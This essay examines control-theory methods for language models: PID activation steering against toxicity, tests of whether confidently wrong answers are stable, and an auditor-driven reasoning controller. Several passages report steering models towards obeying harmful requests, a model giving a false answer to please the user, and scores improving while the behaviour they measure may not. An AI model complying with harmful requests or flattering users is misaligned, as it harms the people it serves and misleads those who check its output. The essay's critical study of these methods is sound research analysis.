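Activation steering is another kind of input, and it often works, though models sometimes recover from it. In a common version, developers run the model on two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones, and average its activations at each layer for each set. The difference between the averages is the steering vector. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activations shifts its output from one kind towards the other.

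Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, interpret the steering vector as an error signal, since it measures the gap between where the activations are and where the developers want them. Adding a multiple of the gap is then proportional control. If we reduce their equation to a single number, each layer turns one gap into the next:

next gap = A × (gap − correction) + w

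Here A is the layer's effect on the gap and w is a disturbance. Suppose A and w are both 1 and the correction removes half of the gap. The gap settles at 2, because the correction then removes 1 and the disturbance adds 1 back. Correcting the whole gap each time would still leave a gap of 1. This is the same kind of leftover error as in the heated room.

The remedy is also the same, which is to add an integral term, here based on the sum of the gaps at earlier layers, and a derivative term to limit the overshoot. Controllers with proportional, integral and derivative terms are called PID controllers and are standard in industry. In an untrained network with 150 layers and in a trained Qwen model, proportional steering left part of the original gap, the integral term removed it with some overshoot, and the derivative term made the overshoot smaller.

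In a toxicity test, the team gave two models 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The table shows the percentage of replies that a classifier flagged.

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 5.80 |
| Mean-AcT, an existing method, applied layer by layer | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| The same with integral and derivative terms | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from the existing method. The new terms add 0.17 and 0.49 points, which is about the size of the uncertainty that Nguyen and colleagues report over ten runs. Steering slightly lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 53.1 to 51.3, though the existing method alone lowered it to 51.8.

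The models' response to different gains is better evidence that the design carries over. More integral gain reduced toxicity up to a point. Too much made the results worse when the proportional gain was small, and a little derivative gain corrected this. An engineer would have predicted this pattern. It also appeared when the team steered models towards obeying harmful requests, where the new terms raised the success rate from 93.3 to 94.9 per cent in one Llama model and from 74.0 to 79.8 per cent in a Gemma model.

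### What counts as time

A control loop needs an ordered series of steps. In the heated room, these are successive readings of one thermometer, but in PID steering they are successive layers of a network. The whole sequence runs while the model computes a single token, then starts again for the next one.

This changes what the theory can guarantee. Each layer has its own weights, whereas the room is the same at every reading. The result about leftover error describes the eventual gap if A and w settle down over many steps, but a model of this size has only a few dozen layers. The term w is also unlike the weather, because it arises from differences between prompts that an average hides.

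Any feedback in these methods happens before the model is put to use. For Mean-AcT, the developers steer one layer, measure the gap at the next and use it to set the next correction, so there is feedback while they prepare the vectors. For ActAdd and Directional Ablation, two other methods that Nguyen and colleagues call proportional control, the averages come from unsteered runs, so no correction affects a later measurement. In all three methods, the vectors then stay the same whatever a user types.

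The proofs treat each layer as approximately linear and limit the size of its effect. One appendix covers what happens beyond this approximation, and another gives evidence about which gains are stable. In the main text, the stability condition for integral action limits the size of a layer's effect but not its direction. If the effect, A, is −0.5, with a proportional gain of 0.5 and an integral gain of 0.1, the condition holds, but the accumulated correction pushes the wrong way and the gap eventually grows by about 4 per cent a layer. Real models probably mostly avoid this, because each layer adds to a running total and keeps most of what was there, but the proof needs this property of the models as an extra assumption.

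Nguyen and colleagues say that, even with that assumption, integral action can cancel only the part of the disturbance that a correction can reach. Similarly, a heater can correct a room's temperature but not its humidity. So they borrowed a design that works in practice and a proof that applies to an averaged, simplified version of the model.

### Stable and wrong

Suppose the thermometer in the heated room reads 3 degrees too high and the controller uses integral action. The room settles at 17°C instead of 20°C. If somebody opens a window, the room cools and then returns to 17°C. This loop is as stable by every measure as one with an accurate thermometer.

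*False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) suggests that a language model may sometimes be stable and coherent when it is confidently wrong. People often assume that such mistakes are fragile, so that a small disturbance would reveal them.

The experiment used yes-or-no factual questions. Okutomi added a little random noise to the numbers that represent each question inside the model, 40 times per question, and measured how far the model's final internal state moved. If wrong answers were fragile, the state should have moved further when the model was confidently wrong than when it was confidently right. The differences were 2.2 per cent for a Llama model, 0.4 per cent for Qwen and 6.1 per cent for a DeepSeek model. Okutomi had set 10 per cent as the limit for a negligible difference. The first two results stayed within that limit even after allowing for chance, but the third was inconclusive.

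This is useful evidence against a simple rule that errors are unstable, but it doesn't show that the errors are fixed points. A system returns to a fixed point after a push, and this test measured only how far one push moved the state. The logged answers to the questions also came from another model, GPT-4.1 mini, so if the two groups are based on those answers, the models under test may not have made the errors themselves.

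Okutomi also tried a prompt that told the models to be critical of their own answers. The prompt made their internal states less sensitive to noise overall, but it did not selectively correct wrong answers. Anyone who treated low sensitivity as a sign of reliability would have counted the prompt as an improvement.

The paper includes a linear model of estimation in which stability doesn't guarantee correctness, and the mathematics is sound for that model. Okutomi presents it as a way of framing the problem and doesn't claim that language models work this way. Only the term "stability" and the warning that something stable can still be wrong carry over to language models.

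### A controller for reasoning

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) applies a PID controller to a model's reasoning. A second language model audits the reasoning without seeing the correct answer, scoring whether each step follows, whether evidence supports the claims, whether the reasoning considers alternatives, and whether causal claims rest on the right kind of evidence. The controller compares the score with a target of 0.8. If the score is too low, the software asks for better reasoning or makes the discussion more adversarial.

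They say that earlier ways of organising such discussions lack stability guarantees, and they offer two such guarantees. Classical PID theory assumes a linear system with fixed behaviour. They concede that a language model isn't one, and call the framework "an approximation". How much the approximation matters depends on what the guarantees cover.

One guarantee is that the correction stays within limits and that the setting for how adversarial the discussion is doesn't oscillate. The first part is almost automatic, because the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the experiments run for at most five rounds. The proof doesn't describe how the model's reasoning responds to criticism, so the correction would stay within limits even if the model ignored every comment.

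The second half has a gap. In each round, the new adversarial setting is a fraction γ of its old value plus the correction. For γ = 0.9, the proof requires a correction of at most 0.1 to keep the setting within its range without hitting a limit. But Chang and Geng's stated condition allows gains that add up to almost 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so meeting it doesn't ensure that the correction stays within 0.1.

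The other guarantee is that a discussion between several models ends quickly, provided their disagreement shrinks on average by a fixed factor in every round. Chang and Geng did check this assumption, and found that the factor was about 0.7 and that the disagreement shrank as required in every round of 94 per cent of runs. At that rate, about a sixth of the original disagreement remains after five rounds, although models can agree quickly on a wrong answer. The main mathematics and causal reasoning tests used one model and an auditor, so there was no disagreement between models to shrink.

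The auditing itself often helped. In one test, adding a confident but false hint to the prompts for 500 arithmetic problems cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 96.2 to 90.2 per cent. After a firm audit, it rose to 96.6. The auditor could catch a model that calculated 45 and then answered 50 to please the user. But on questions about cause and effect, GPT-4o did 2.2 points worse after the audit. In 51 cases no model recovered under any form of criticism. Chang and Geng blame reasoning that was coherent but wrong, which an audit that measures coherence would not flag.

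### The score and the behaviour

Every result here concerns a score from a formality scorer, a toxicity classifier or an auditor. A controller can hold steady only what its sensor measures, as in the example of the lamp beside the thermostat, so a guarantee about the score applies to the behaviour only to the extent that the scorer is accurate.

Chang and Geng tested this by having both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judge the same responses. With GPT-4o as judge, criticism appeared to correct more answers than it made wrong in four of five models. With GPT-5.2, it appeared to do so in only one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result changed from a net gain of 30 answers to a net loss of 11.

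A score can also improve while something else gets worse. Okutomi built a strict gate that let a model answer only if it could report no reason for doubt. On the held-out questions, confident mistakes fell from 20.9 per cent to 1.5 per cent. But the model now answered only half of the questions and got half of those right, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. When it had to answer every question, it got 63 per cent right.

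The toxicity figures may have a similar problem. Suppose a classifier flags 50 replies in 1,000 before steering and 6 afterwards, roughly an eightfold reduction. If it caught half of the toxic replies before steering, there were 100. If steering also changed how the model words its insults, so that the classifier now catches only one toxic reply in ten, there are still 60. A proof that the controller had removed the whole error would not reveal this. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to judge a sample of the unflagged replies from before and after steering, without telling them which were which, and count the ones judged toxic.
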